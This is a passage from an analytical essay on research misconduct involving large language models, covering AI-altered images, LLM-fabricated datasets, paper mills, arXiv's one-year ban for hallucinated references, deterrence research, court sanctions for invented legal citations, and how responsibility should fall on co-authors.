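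Altering a real photograph is harder to judge. On 18 April 2026, the *New England Journal of Medicine* published a picture of black casts from the airways of a man with lung damage from a forest fire. A commenter noticed that the numbers on the tape measure beside the casts made no sense. The authors admitted they had used an AI tool to move the tape measure, said they had not known the journal's policy, and retracted the item on 29 April. Retraction Watch's *NEJM retracts case study for AI-manipulated imagery* (2026) reports that one author, Xiangdong Mu, said the change affected no clinical information and that the journal had the raw images.

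One reader of that article thought a correction with the original picture would have been more proportionate. Another asked how anyone could trust the rest of the image. If the raw images matched Mu's account, a correction would have repaired the record. But the tape measure was part of the evidence because it showed readers how large the casts were, and the article depended on a single striking picture. Retraction was a reasonable way to protect readers, though it would be a poor reason to treat the authors as if they had invented the patient.

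A watermark can show where an image came from but not what the author meant by it. In June 2026, Lanzhou University and the *Journal of Membrane Science* each opened an investigation into a paper that reportedly contained a watermark from the chatbot Doubao, according to Global Times' *Lanzhou University launches investigation into its faculty member's paper* (2026). An overlooked watermark is a sign of carelessness but does not rule out dishonesty, so the investigators will need to know whether the figure was an illustration or was presented as a real observation.

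### Invented datasets

Someone who asks an LLM for patient data that support a chosen conclusion knows that the patients do not exist. Readers will believe that real people received the treatment, and doctors may change how they treat their own patients.

In 2023 Andrea Taloni and two colleagues showed in *JAMA Ophthalmology* that GPT-4 could fabricate a dataset comparing two cornea operations, with results that wrongly favoured one of them. Two statisticians examined the dataset for *Nature* and found signs of forgery: many patients' names did not fit their recorded sex, measurements before and after surgery were uncorrelated, and too many ages ended in 7 or 8.

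Those mistakes are easy to test for, so a forger with a current model could probably find and fix them before submission. Statistical screening is still worth doing because many forgers are lazy, but passing it doesn't prove that a dataset is genuine. The Jr. AI Scientist paper warns that reviewers cannot reliably spot an invented ablation study and that someone would have to examine the result files.

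Even with the files, searching an agent's output for a reported number is a poor way to catch misattribution. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues tried this, between 87% and 95% of the misattributed numbers passed. They built a stricter checker that also tests whether the surrounding text identifies the right experiment. Human annotators judged 78 of the 85 numbers it certified to be traceable to the right source, so a certified number is probably sound. But the checker could certify only about a quarter of the numbers they tested, and most of the others were also traceable, so a lack of certification does not prove that the author did anything wrong.

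### Records that separate carelessness from fraud

Suppose an author tries to upload a spreadsheet of data from 200 real patients, the upload fails, and the LLM invents 200 patients and analyses them instead. An author who doesn't notice, and doesn't know this can happen, is negligent. One who saw a warning about simulated data and submitted the table anyway, without caring whether it was true, is reckless. A third author, who has no spreadsheet and asks the LLM for 200 patients whose blood pressure improves, is fabricating data deliberately. All three could publish the same table, so investigators have to look at the records behind it to tell these cases apart.

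| Record | Negligent author | Reckless author | Fraudulent author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw data | Real data exist but give different results | Real data exist, but the author ignored a reason to compare them with the table | No real data, or a file created after the results |
| Prompts | Ask for an analysis of a real file | Ask for an analysis, with a warning in the reply or an earlier error that the author had seen | Ask for data that show a chosen effect |
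| Code and logs | Show a failed upload that the author overlooked | Show that the author knew of the failure and carried on | Show repeated attempts to get a convincing result, or efforts to hide where it came from |

No single record is conclusive. A request for 200 imaginary patients may be innocent, because researchers often test their code on synthetic data. NIH and Office of Research Integrity staff warn against generating data with AI "and claiming it was obtained another way", so whether the request points to misconduct depends on how the author later described the data. A methods section that says the data came from 200 patients recruited at a hospital is false. The author may still have confused a test file with the real one, which is more believable if the real file exists.

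Raw data are usually the best evidence because they are hard to supply for a study that never took place. A laboratory study leaves instrument files, orders for materials and dated notes, and a clinical study leaves consent forms and hospital records. A forger could generate some of these but would find it harder to fake the matching records held by a hospital or supplier. Missing data are weaker evidence of fraud because honest researchers also lose files.

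Investigators need to secure AI records quickly. Ankura advises institutions to decide when to preserve prompts, outputs, uploaded files, model information and intermediate files, which may be on personal devices or an AI company's servers. The federal guidance does not specify which of these records researchers must keep, so if a chat log was already missing before the complaint, investigators should give its absence little weight.

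A journal can't force an author to hand over records, but it can act on a refusal without proving fraud. In 2026 the psychology journal *Technology, Mind, and Behavior* retracted a survey of 1,923 adults about using AI at work after its sole author refused to share the data with the editors, according to Retraction Watch. The refusal is a sound reason to stop relying on the paper, but it isn't evidence that an LLM produced the data. Confidentiality may be a good reason not to publish patient data, but it is rarely a good reason to withhold the data from an investigator who can protect them.

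### Few formal findings so far

Formal misconduct findings about LLM-made data appear to be rare. The US Office of Research Integrity (ORI, 2026) closed 127 cases of all kinds in 2025, excluding 50 administrative closures, and only two ended in findings of misconduct. Its first three findings of 2026 do not seem to concern LLMs either. In one case, Andrade falsified data in grant applications. Retraction Watch's *Former Mount Sinai postdoc falsified images in grant updates, ORI says* describes a second, in which Chen-Yeh Ke intentionally falsified images in an unpublished manuscript and reported the results in two progress reports to a funder.

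The third was Fernandez, who received the fifteen-year debarment. The finding covers 12 papers, four unpublished manuscripts, a presentation and three grant applications. Retraction Watch reports that the allegations arose 17 years earlier, long before ChatGPT existed. Few cases take so long, but investigations are slow enough that many cases involving LLM-made data from 2025 may not have reached a public finding.

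A shortage of findings is therefore weak evidence that authors seldom invent data with LLMs. It also means there is no established scale of penalties for this misconduct. The closest precedents are penalties for altering images or making up data by other means, such as the Chinese ten-year funding bans for buying false data and the American exclusions of three years or more.

### Paper mills

LLMs make paper mills cheaper to run because one person can quickly produce many different manuscripts, complete with results. They also make copying harder to detect. According to Ankura, the federal guidance on generative AI warns that plagiarism software may miss copied material in AI-generated text.

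Elle O'Brien, a data scientist at the University of Michigan, found a suspicious paper through a citation alert. It was a rewritten version of a preprint by O'Brien and two colleagues, and it belonged to a network of fake articles. The six authors named on it did not exist, although three had the same university affiliations as the real authors. Retraction Watch reported that one of O'Brien's colleagues thought the text read as if somebody had told ChatGPT to rephrase the original. Banning the six named authors would achieve nothing, and their universities would have nobody to investigate if they received a complaint.

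Some outlets do little to stop such papers. A mathematics education researcher, tired of invitations from dubious journals, sent the *Clinical Journal of Obstetrics and Gynecology* a ChatGPT-written manuscript about pregnancy cravings for prime numbers, and the journal published it.

Publishers respond to organised fraud with measures they would not use against one careless author. Taylor & Francis's journal *Bioengineered* began investigating a surge in submissions and requests to change authorship in 2021. In July 2025 the publisher stopped taking new submissions and announced that it had put an "under investigation" notice on more than 1,000 articles. Clarivate had already removed the journal from its citation index, Web of Science. In October 2026 the journal retracted 119 papers, according to Retraction Watch's *Bioengineered retracts 119 more papers as investigation continues* (2026).

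The problems at *Bioengineered* began before ChatGPT, so they show how publishers deal with paper mills in general, not what LLMs have done. Publishers can look for patterns across papers, such as shared images or sudden changes of authorship, that would mean little in one manuscript. They can also check mills' advertisements. In May 2026, Retraction Watch linked to a report that had found publication offers for 1,700 papers. An advertisement that matches a later paper is good evidence of a sale, whether a person or an LLM wrote the text.

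These measures also affect honest authors. Somebody who did their own research and published it in *Bioengineered* may have had a warning on the article for more than a year, and the journal's removal from Web of Science affected every author. Such collective measures are justified to protect readers while the publisher investigates, but not as punishment. The publisher should clear sound papers as promptly as it retracts false ones, and an employer should not treat a warning as a finding against the author.

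Preprint servers have fewer ways to fight organised fraud. arXiv's endorsement requirement and submission cap, and SocArXiv's ORCID requirement, make it harder to submit papers in bulk under false names. These rules apply before anyone has proved fraud, which is useful against a mill that can replace a banned account within minutes. A mill can still get around them if it has real customers with their own accounts, so a server that discovers one customer should look for others with similar papers.

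### Whether using an LLM should change the penalty

The LLM's involvement is a poor argument for a lighter penalty when an author knowingly asked it for false figures. The LLM's role does matter if the author did not know the figures were false, but only because the fabrication was then not deliberate. The time saved is not a mitigating factor either, since fabricated data mislead readers equally however long they took to invent.

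Deterrence is an argument for punishing fabrication more heavily when it is done with an LLM, because an LLM lets one person invent more data in less time and makes the forgery harder to detect. But someone who invents one table with ChatGPT has done no more harm than someone who types the same numbers into a spreadsheet, and deserves no heavier penalty.

In the US, NSF's definition of misconduct applies with or without AI tools, and the Office of Research Integrity tells institutions to judge whether research followed accepted practices "regardless of how generative AI is used".

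The existing sentencing factors cover what makes some LLM cases worse. An author who used an LLM to invent data for ten papers should receive a heavier penalty because of the number of papers. An author who had an LLM remove signs of forgery planned the deception more carefully, and that should also increase the penalty, as it would for someone who removed them by hand.

An author may also have broken a separate rule about AI. NIH does not consider applications that AI has substantially developed. Ohio State's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Research Guidelines* quote NIH's warning that it may disallow costs, suspend the grant or end it if it detects AI use after making an award. A researcher who invented preliminary data with an LLM and had it write most of the application could therefore face consequences for both. NIH has reason to act on the application because an LLM wrote most of it,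 but the penalty for inventing the data should be the same as if the researcher had done so without an LLM.

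## The case for and against long bans for carelessness

Researchers disagreed about arXiv's one-year ban as soon as Dietterich announced it. Jim Miller, an economist at Smith College, compared an invented reference to driving slightly over the speed limit, which he said deserves a ticket but not "the death penalty". Other users of X called Miller a fraud and a "pathetic loser", and one promised to complain to the college. Stephen Vainker, who has criticised the British Educational Research Association, thinks a year "should be an absolute minimum". *Do we need harsher sanctions for research misconduct?* (Grove, 2026) reports both views. Nobody appears to have surveyed researchers about the ban, so these posts are a poor guide to what most of them think.

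### What one bad reference shows

Dietterich's main argument is that citing a nonexistent paper undermines trust in the authors. Checking that a paper exists takes a minute, so authors who didn't do it have probably skipped harder checks as well. "What else are they not checking for?" he asked in an interview with Nature. David Sanders, a biologist at Purdue University known for work on research integrity, extends this doubt to the data and thinks the loss of trust justifies retraction as well as a ban, even if the authors insist that their main conclusions are unaffected.

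Zhao and colleagues see the higher rate of hallucinated references in manuscripts that arXiv rejected as a sign that such references tend to accompany other faults. But that rate is an average over thousands of manuscripts, so it can't show whether a particular author's experiment is sound.

Miller and Eric Rasmusen, an economist at Indiana University, reply that a faulty reference is weak evidence that a discovery is wrong. Rasmusen thinks good researchers shouldn't waste their talent on page numbers. That is reasonable for page numbers, but an author who cites a nonexistent paper is claiming support from something they cannot have read. Miller argues more convincingly that an invented reference is easy to expose, and that citing a real paper for a claim it doesn't contain does much more damage.

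The degree of distrust should depend on what the moderators found. If the results section still contains a chatbot's note to insert the real numbers, nobody read that section properly. But a paper with one false reference among forty, cited in a background paragraph, could still report a careful experiment by someone who rushed the introduction.

arXiv can refuse a paper that contains an invented reference, but banning its authors for a year relies on a prediction about their later papers. The ban protects readers if most people who submit one invented reference go on to submit more, but it mainly punishes the authors if most never do it again. arXiv could check by finding authors whose first invented reference it missed and counting how many of their later papers contain another.

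### Enforcement, paper mills and moderators' time

Anna Abalkina, who supports the ban, told Times Higher Education that "we have a lot of rules but not so many enforcement mechanisms." Journals and universities have long told authors to check their references, usually without consequences for those who don't. Vainker thinks retractions were enough when everyone in a field knew one another and feared for their reputation, but doubts that many authors still fear getting caught.

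Abalkina also regards paper mills as the main target and points out that authors can appeal. Dietterich told Nature that some of the AI-generated content comes from mills. But a ban does more harm to a doctoral student, who publishes under their own name, than to a mill, which can replace a banned account. Most affected papers look more like ordinary carelessness than organised fraud, so a ban aimed at mills may fall mostly on other people. An appeal helps them only if arXiv accepts carelessness as a reason to shorten the ban.

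A stronger argument for bans is that they save moderators' time. The Economist Writing Every Day (2026) blog quotes a post by Sigurðsson, who says that arXiv rejects some egregious material and that the extra penalties are largely there "so n00bs and bad actors don't trash us trying repeatedly". Without a ban, someone can submit one bad paper after another, and a volunteer has to deal with each. It seems unfair to make volunteers check work that its own authors refuse to read.

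Bans also have an advantage over general restrictions because they target the people responsible. Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv's monthly cap applies to everyone, although arXiv itself blames a small share of authors for the strain, and argues that the remedy should target those authors.

But Sigurðsson's reason concerns people who try repeatedly, and the ban applies to a first offence. Someone who submits one careless paper a year adds very little to moderators' work. Banning people only after a second or third bad paper would deal with repeat submitters just as well, though moderators would have to reject one or two more papers from each of them.

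### The cost of checking

Authors who have read the works they cite already know that those works exist. Others can check quickly. The median paper in *HalluCitation Matters* has 39 references, so confirming that all of them are real would take 78 minutes at two minutes each. Sanders calls the task "so easy nowadays", and that ease makes skipping it more blameworthy.

Miller objects that some authors' time is worth thousands of dollars an hour, but such an author can pay someone else to look up the references. Luca Ambrogioni, an AI researcher at the Donders Institute in the Netherlands, objects more convincingly that papers are long and that even good work may have a copying error in its supplementary material (Wilkins, 2026, *Academics in Meltdown Now That They're Responsible for AI Hallucinations*).

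If a careful author has a hypothetical 0.5% chance of leaving a chatbot remark or an invented reference in any one paper, the chance of at least one such slip over 100 papers is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%. Under a policy that punishes a first offence without considering the author's record, a productive researcher who almost always checks could easily receive the same ban as a newcomer who never does.

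Miller's own comparison with speeding also supports graduated penalties rather than leniency. Keeping to the speed limit takes almost no effort, yet a first minor offence usually brings a fine, while drivers who keep speeding can lose their licence. Checking is easy, which is a good reason to punish those who don't do it, but not to start with the heaviest penalty.

### Carelessness and deceit under one rule

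A fixed penalty spares moderators from investigating motives. They can't interview every author or read their chat logs, and an author who writes a moving apology should not receive a lighter penalty than one who writes poor English. The Next Web (2026), which calls the ban "a modest penalty for a serious offence", points out that a narrow rule also lets arXiv avoid judging whether AI-assisted writing is acceptable.

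The main objection to a one-year ban is that it treats carelessness like deceit. An author who asks a chatbot for impressive references to pad out a weak paper gets the same penalty as one who forgot to check a single reference that an LLM invented. Ambrogioni thinks that leaving a prompt in a paper is sloppy, but that a lasting penalty for being sloppy once is absurd.

arXiv could answer much of this objection without asking about anyone's motives. Moderators can see how many references are invented, whether the main claims rely on them, whether there are placeholder numbers in the results and whether the author has done it before. A published scale based on those facts would be nearly as predictable as a flat year. It wouldn't separate a careless author from a dishonest one perfectly, but a paper with fifteen invented references would at least bring a heavier penalty than a paper with one.

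Vitomir Kovanovic of Adelaide University points out in ScienceAlert (2026) that arXiv has no equivalent ban for people who promote discredited theories, use poor evidence or argue illogically, though such papers can mislead readers more than a false reference does. Valeri Kremnev, who co-founded an AI company in Berlin, supports the ban but wonders why arXiv singles out hallucinations. He would like it to fight all low-quality work.

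Starting with hallucinated references makes sense because moderators can establish that a cited paper doesn't exist without judging anybody's science, which makes the rule easier to apply fairly. But the ban then depends more on what arXiv can prove than on what does harm, so the ease of proof shouldn't make the penalty heavier.

### Who loses most from a year's exclusion

A one-year ban takes up a quarter of a four-year doctorate but only a thirtieth of a thirty-year career. A student who can't post a paper may lose the chance to show it to employers before applying for jobs, while a professor with an established reputation can usually wait. Neal Amin, a former neuroscientist who now runs a biotechnology company, called the ban an overreaction and the start of gatekeeping.

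Defenders of long bans can reply that a banned student can still submit to journals and conferences, post the manuscript on a personal website and email it to colleagues. They can add that arXiv would struggle to give students shorter bans, because research groups could then have students submit the group's riskier papers. Both replies are sound, but they are much less reassuring in fields where people expect new work on arXiv within days.

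Some early criticism was about the peer-review requirement that follows the ban. Joy Buchanan, an economist, argued on the Economist Writing Every Day blog that it amounted to a lifetime ban from using arXiv for preprints. According to Sigurðsson's later account, the requirement typically ends after three papers, which answers most of this complaint.

### Selective enforcement and hidden signs

Reese Richardson objects that banning every offender would overwhelm arXiv's staff, while banning only a few would deter hardly anyone. This objection also raises a question of fairness.

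Minas Karamanis, commenting on the 4gravitons blog, expects arXiv to give a well-known professor an email and a second chance, but to ban a postdoctoral researcher from a less well-connected institution for a year. The blog's author agrees that arXiv would apply the rule unevenly but thinks the rule is hard to break by accident, because it covers only obvious things such as chatbot remarks left in the text. Karamanis replies that many people he knows already have an AI coding tool write their papers directly.

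Karamanis offers no evidence that arXiv favours professors. Catching only some offenders, as speed cameras do, is not unfair in itself, but it becomes unfair when who gets caught depends on something irrelevant, such as fame or polished English. arXiv could reduce that risk by checking the reference lists of a random sample of submissions. At about 1,300 submissions a day, a 2% sample would be 26 papers, which a small team could manage if software did the first search and authors answered the first query.

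Authors may also learn to remove the evidence without fixing the errors. An author can search a manuscript for a phrase like "would you like me to" in seconds, and can run a reference checker and replace each invented paper with a real one they haven't read. The paper then shows fewer signs of carelessness, but its claims are no better supported. Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that the site's tools have a short useful life, partly because users react to arXiv's measures.

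This objection is stronger for chatbot remarks than for references. Deleting a remark leaves the unread text around it unchanged, but replacing an invented paper with a real one gives readers something they can open, so they can discover that it doesn't support the claim. This modest improvement comes from the checking, so a shorter penalty might have produced it too.

### Certainty and severity

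Deterrence depends on both the length of a ban and the chance of getting one. Suppose arXiv bans 2% of authors who submit an invented reference, for 12 months each. The expected loss is 0.02 × 12 = 0.24 months, or about a week. If it instead banned half of them for three months each, the expected loss would be 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 months, about six times as much. To match that with a 2% chance of punishment, arXiv would have to ban people for 75 months, or more than six years.

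The percentages are hypothetical, since arXiv does not publish the number of its bans. The calculation assumes that every month of a ban harms the author equally, that authors know the odds and weigh them accurately, and that the ban is the only consequence of getting caught. It leaves out the peer-review requirement that follows the one-year ban.

Changing these assumptions changes the result, though not always in the same direction. Somebody who posts one paper a year may lose nothing from a three-month ban, which favours the longer one. Counting the embarrassment of getting caught favours the more certain ban. If that embarrassment is as unpleasant as two extra months of exclusion, the expected losses become 0.02 × 14 = 0.28 months for the longer ban and 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 months for the shorter, more certain one, which is almost nine times as much.

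Careless authors also don't know that their paper contains an invented reference. For an author who puts the chance at 5%, a one-week ban is an expected loss of about eight hours of access to arXiv. Few people would spend an hour checking references to avoid that.

Supporters of more certain punishment rarely mention that it can increase the total time people are banned, even when each ban is shorter. Among 1,000 offending authors, the first policy imposes 20 bans totalling 240 months, while the second imposes 500 shorter bans totalling 1,500 months. The second policy would therefore keep people off arXiv for longer in total unless the number of offenders fell by at least 84%. If arXiv starts catching most invented references, it will need a response to first offences that is lighter than a ban.

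Research on crime supports the emphasis on certainty. Nagin's *Deterrence* reviews five studies that he finds convincing. In a randomised trial, the imminent threat of even a short time in jail made people much more likely to pay overdue fines. California's "three strikes" law, which threatened 25 years or more in prison for a third serious offence, reduced arrests among people with two strikes by about 20%, but its costs probably far exceeded its benefits. Longer sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect, and two studies found the same for the harsher penalties that young people face when they reach adulthood.

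Nagin concludes that the chance of getting caught matters more than the severity of the punishment, and that lengthening an already long sentence achieves little. The first increments of punishment still matter, because the consequences have to be "sufficiently costly". NIJ's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary from the US Justice Department, adds that long sentences fail to deter partly because offenders know little about the penalties for particular crimes. For arXiv, this suggests that going from no penalty to a short ban probably matters more than extending a ban from three months to twelve, provided that authors know about the penalty.

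Prison is very different from a ban from a preprint server, and the people in these studies mostly knew they were breaking the law. But an author chooses whether to spend an hour checking, and a threat can influence that choice. Its effect depends on the risk the author perceives. Tyler (2024), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, names the perceived certainty of punishment as the most important factor, but warns that deterrence is a costly way to gain small improvements in compliance.

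Some writers on research fraud want harsher penalties. *Criminalization of scientific misconduct* describes Redman and Caplan's argument that penalties cannot deter a junior researcher if the worst penalty is no worse than what ordinarily happens to those who fail to publish in leading journals. The argument makes sense for fabrication, where a false result could make a career. But skipping a reference check saves only about an hour, so a much smaller penalty should outweigh the benefit.

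There is little direct evidence about researchers. *Knowledge, attitudes and practices about research misconduct among medical residents* surveyed 6,200 young doctors in southwest China. Of those who reported committing misconduct, 65% thought the consequences were slight, compared with 6% of the others. They may think so because they went unpunished, so the correlation may not mean that tougher penalties would help. Residents who had taken a course on research integrity also had about four times the odds of reporting misconduct. Presumably the courses did not cause it, which is another reason to be cautious about inferring causes from the survey's correlations.

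Courts have much more experience than arXiv with punishing invented citations, and their results are not encouraging. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker with 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. Rodriguez (2026), reviewing decisions against lawyers under the main federal rule on improper filings, calls the sanctions inconsistent and concludes that they have failed to deter. The rising total doesn't prove that they failed, since far more people now use LLMs and there might have been even more cases without sanctions. Many of the filings also come from people without a lawyer, and fines they have never heard of can't deter them. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) reports that these people often don't know that AI can invent a case.

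### Comparisons with debarment and with sanctions on lawyers

A US researcher who fabricates data and loses federal funding usually loses it for three years. A one-year arXiv ban for one careless reference is a third as long, which seems too long for carelessness, but the banned researcher keeps their salary, grants and laboratory, and can publish in any journal that will accept the work. A researcher debarred from federal funding can still publish anywhere, but may have no money to do research and may lose their job.

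The comparison also depends on the person. A theoretical physicist outside the United States might not notice a federal debarment but could find a year without arXiv very damaging. The reverse would be true for a biomedical researcher who lives on federal grants and never uses arXiv. No fixed conversion between months of debarment and months of an arXiv ban would be right for both.

Debarment normally follows a long investigation in which the researcher can see and answer the evidence, whereas an author can object to arXiv's ban only after arXiv imposes it. A quick procedure is reasonable for a small penalty, but the more a ban harms an author, the stronger the case for hearing from them first. If carelessness brings a one-year ban, deliberate fabrication should bring a clearly longer one, but arXiv's announced rule doesn't set a longer ban for it.

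Courts have graded their sanctions more finely, although not very consistently. Feldman reviewed 100 recent cases in *After the Hallucination* (2026) and found that the seriousness of the error set the baseline, while candour, delay, concealment and blaming others often determined the final severity. In January 2026 a federal judge in Pennsylvania sanctioned two lawyers over the same eight or more invented cases, ordering one to pay $4,000 to a legal charity and the other to share his firm's new AI policy with a lawyers' group (Bloomberg Law, *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine*, 2026). The legal technology company Vaquill reports that the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, fined a lawyer $2,500 and said it would probably have been more lenient had the lawyer been forthcoming. Another appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, suspended two immigration lawyers for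 six months after what Law360's *9th Circ. Suspends 2 Attys For 6 Months Over AI Hallucinations* describes as an "extraordinary confession" that they had not vetted their citations. The Board of Immigration Appeals found in *Matter of Mike Singh SETHI, Attorney* (2026) that one of the two had also made false statements about using AI, and it suspended him for six months as well. In November the Ohio Supreme Court suspended a lawyer indefinitely for dishonesty about four invented cases, but she had also neglected clients and owed more than $647,000 in court judgments (Court News Ohio, *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations*, 2026).

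A six-month suspension may be harsher for a lawyer than a year's ban is for an arXiv author, because the lawyer loses income and the author usually doesn't. Invented cases can also mislead a judge who is about to decide someone's deportation. Even for courts, *Reasonable or Overreach?* (Artigliere and Hamilton, 2025) questions whether harsh sanctions are justified when the substantive harm is typically minimal, and argues that judges should separate honest mistakes from recklessness. arXiv could most easily borrow the courts' practice of giving credit for candour. An author who admits the mistake and corrects the paper within days could receive a warning, while one who insists that a nonexistent paper is real could receive a ban.

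### Alternatives to a long ban

The mildest alternative is to return the paper for correction. *HalluCitation Matters* considers this sufficient in many cases where a paper has only a few hallucinated references, partly because the authors may have copied them from a faulty database. An honest author ends up with a corrected paper, and readers are no worse off. But authors could leave the checking to arXiv and fix whatever it finds. *HalluCitation Matters* also notes that conferences often can't tell whether authors made the corrections they promised. A server could require the author to mark each changed reference and state which claim it supports, and could keep a record of every return.

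That record would make it possible to warn first and ban later. A warning does almost no harm to a careful author. It also makes the author aware of the risk, so a ban for a second offence would punish something closer to recklessness than to negligence.

If arXiv warned authors before banning them, everybody could commit one offence without being banned, and a paper mill with a hundred accounts could commit a hundred. arXiv could skip the warning for the worst papers, such as those with placeholder results or a mostly invented reference list. It could also promise never to ban authors for an error that they report in their own posted paper, since a strict one-strike rule gives them a reason to keep quiet. Sholto David, who has exposed many altered images in scientific papers, similarly thinks that penalising universities for retractions may discourage them from retracting bad research.

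Mandatory checks at submission would raise the chance of detection the most. Kovanovic prefers them to harsh sanctions and suggests having an AI system look up every reference and a person examine the doubtful ones. Work on legal citations suggests that AI agents are becoming good at looking up references. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson planted errors in excerpts from legal briefs and gave GPT-5 access to legal databases and the web. It caught all the nonexistent cases and 84% of the real cases that the briefs misrepresented. Checking what a source says is much more valuable than checking that it exists, and would make it harder to get away with citing real papers without reading them.

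Those figures measure how many errors the agent caught, but not how many sound citations it wrongly flagged. Current reference checkers raise false alarms so often that a check at submission should lead only to a question for the author. An author who sees the question and still submits the invented reference has a much weaker excuse. Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that the difficulty is testing and deploying the tools rather than a lack of them, which is a real obstacle for a server that depends on volunteers.

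arXiv could also attach a public note to a paper, stating which references nobody can trace. This helps readers at once and needs no finding about motive. It may deter as well, since Nagin attributes part of the effect of getting caught to embarrassment and lost standing. But a note that stays on a paper for ever could hurt an author more than a year's ban, particularly if employers or funders start counting such notes. India's main research funding agency will soon require applicants to declare retractions from the past five years. Achal Agrawal, who lobbied for this, accepts that it will sometimes be unfair. A fair note would say when the author corrected the reference and would disappear from the latest version once they had.

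Shorter bans fit the evidence on deterrence better than long ones and leave room for harsher penalties for worse conduct. A three-month ban would disrupt someone who posts often, but an occasional author might not notice it. For occasional authors, it would make more sense to apply the sanction to a set number of papers instead of months. arXiv could require someone to check and sign for the reference list in each of the author's next three submissions, much as US officials sometimes require certification from researchers guilty of misconduct. This would address the careless citation and let the author keep posting.

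The 4gravitons blog proposes making invented references impossible instead. Physicists already copy most of their citations from the INSPIRE database, so arXiv could make every ordinary citation a link to a real paper and show an error message when no such paper exists. Sylvain Ribault, a reader, replied that few Wikipedia editors use a similar system, Cite Q, because typing a reference is easier unless someone has already entered the work. A voluntary version on arXiv would probably also attract few users, with the authors who most need it adopting it last.

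*A controversial proposal for hallucinated references*, published in August 2026 by the software engineering researcher Diomidis Spinellis, proposes a stricter version in which every paper would carry machine-readable details of each cited work, taken from the agencies that register DOIs. A program would compare those details with the agency's records, then compare the visible reference with the details. If an LLM had invented the details or the reference, at least one comparison would show a mismatch. The program would also count the references without a DOI, which people would have to check by hand. This should produce far fewer false alarms than reading references from a PDF, though it would reproduce any mistakes in the official records and be less useful in fields that cite many old books and theses.

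Spinellis himself doubts that this is worth doing, because it proves that a work exists but not that it supports the claim. He compares correct but pointless references to the wooden headphones of a cargo cult. A long reference list used to show that an author had studied the field, but an LLM can now produce one in seconds. He proposes that journals and conferences ask for fewer references, each tied to a particular claim, and replace the usual survey of related work with an archived record of an AI-assisted literature search.

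Fewer references would make checking much easier. If a checker wrongly flags 1% of real references, a clean paper with 40 references has about a 33% chance of a false alarm, while one with ten has less than a 10% chance. The authors would also be more likely to have read all ten. The second half of the proposal is harder to accept. Spinellis points out that Einstein's 1905 paper on special relativity has no references, but most papers depend much more directly on earlier work, and their readers need to know which work. A log of an AI system's search could be as long and unread as the reference list it replaced, and a referee would have to trust the system's account of what it found.

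## Deciding which authors are punished and hearing their appeals

Most papers have several authors, and often only one or two of them compiled the reference list. arXiv doesn't try to find out which. Dietterich's announcement, which FlowingData (2026) reproduced, makes each author responsible for everything in the paper, "irrespective of how the contents were generated". Every author, including those who never saw the reference list, can therefore lose a year's access because of one invented reference.

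### Answering for the whole paper

Joint responsibility has a good practical defence. arXiv's main evidence is the paper, which doesn't show who pasted in a reference. If arXiv had to prove who did it, five authors could each blame another and all keep their access. Joint responsibility also gives every author a reason to ask whether somebody has checked the references. Confirming that a work exists takes no expertise, so a statistician can look up a sociology article as easily as a sociologist can.

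Holding every author responsible for every reference fits less well with how people divide the work. Suppose a statistician analyses the data for a medical study and approves a draft, and the lead author then adds six references the night before submission. The statistician could not have caught an error in those references. Even when the list is complete, having everyone check it would waste time. Six authors who each spend two minutes on each of 40 references would spend eight hours in total on a job that one of them could do in 80 minutes. A sensible team gives the job to one person. The others should ask whether that person opened the cited works, and should see the final version before it is submitted.

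Rejecting or correcting a paper affects every author, which is fair because readers need protection whoever made the mistake. A ban punishes a person, so it should depend on what that person did. If all co-authors are banned together, the total punishment grows with the size of the team. With a one-year ban, a sole author who submits an invented reference loses one year of access, while a team of six loses six years in total, although the reference misleads readers no more.

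The ban could also affect people who had nothing to do with the paper. Neither Dietterich's announcement nor Sigurðsson's later account makes clear whether a colleague can post a paper that lists a banned author. If colleagues can't, banning a supervisor also stops that supervisor's other students from posting their joint papers, but if they can, a banned author can get around the ban by asking a colleague to submit.

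Misconduct rules avoid these problems by requiring a finding about each person. A US investigation committee has to identify who was responsible and what they knew, so a co-author who trusted a colleague and had no reason for doubt should not be punished. In the Chinese paper-mill cases, co-authors generally received much lighter penalties than lead authors. But those decisions require investigators who can question people and read their drafts, which arXiv doesn't have.

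arXiv could compromise by presuming that all the authors are responsible and letting each of them rebut it. An author might produce an email asking who had checked the references, or a dated draft showing that somebody added the false one after the author had approved the paper. This would leave the work of gathering evidence to the authors. The danger is that a research group will get its most junior member to accept the blame, so arXiv should be wary of a confession from someone whose degree or salary depends on the other authors.

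### Large collaborations

arXiv already makes an exception for very large teams. Some physics papers have thousands of authors, and Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that arXiv would not suspend them all. It would trust the collaboration to identify the member who posted the paper without clearance and to impose the main sanction. arXiv would still flag that person for close inspection and might suspend them itself. Sigurðsson said there had been several cases of members bypassing their collaboration's internal process, and of outsiders adding a collaboration to a paper without notifying it.

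The exception makes sense because a collaboration with an internal process can usually tell who skipped it. It is less clear what would happen if the collaboration had cleared the paper after its reviewers missed the invented reference, since no member would have skipped the process.

Sigurðsson did not say how large a team must be to qualify. Twenty geneticists may divide their work as sharply as two thousand physicists, so the number of authors is a poor test. A better test would be whether the team can show who did what, which a small group could do by recording who checked the references.

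As it stands, the exception will help few at-risk authors, because the joint rule will usually apply to the small and early-career teams in which Zhao and colleagues found most problems.

### Names added without consent

Sigurðsson says joint responsibility applies only if everyone listed has consented to it. Adding someone without their knowledge is "a major academic misconduct", and arXiv would generally refer such a case to the relevant institutions.

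Without this condition, it would be easy to get a rival banned. Someone could have an LLM write a short paper, leave a chatbot remark in it, list the rival as second author and submit it from a new account. The evidence of unchecked LLM output would be incontrovertible, but it wouldn't show that the rival had done anything wrong. Someone might also add a well-known researcher's name to make a bad paper look respectable.

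The best protection is to ask each listed author whether they approved the paper before banning them, and not to treat silence as consent. Many journals already email co-authors when a paper arrives. arXiv should take the addresses from university websites or earlier papers, because a dishonest submitter can supply a false one. ORCIDs are public, so typing one into a form proves little, but having co-authors log in to their ORCID accounts to confirm the paper gives much better evidence.

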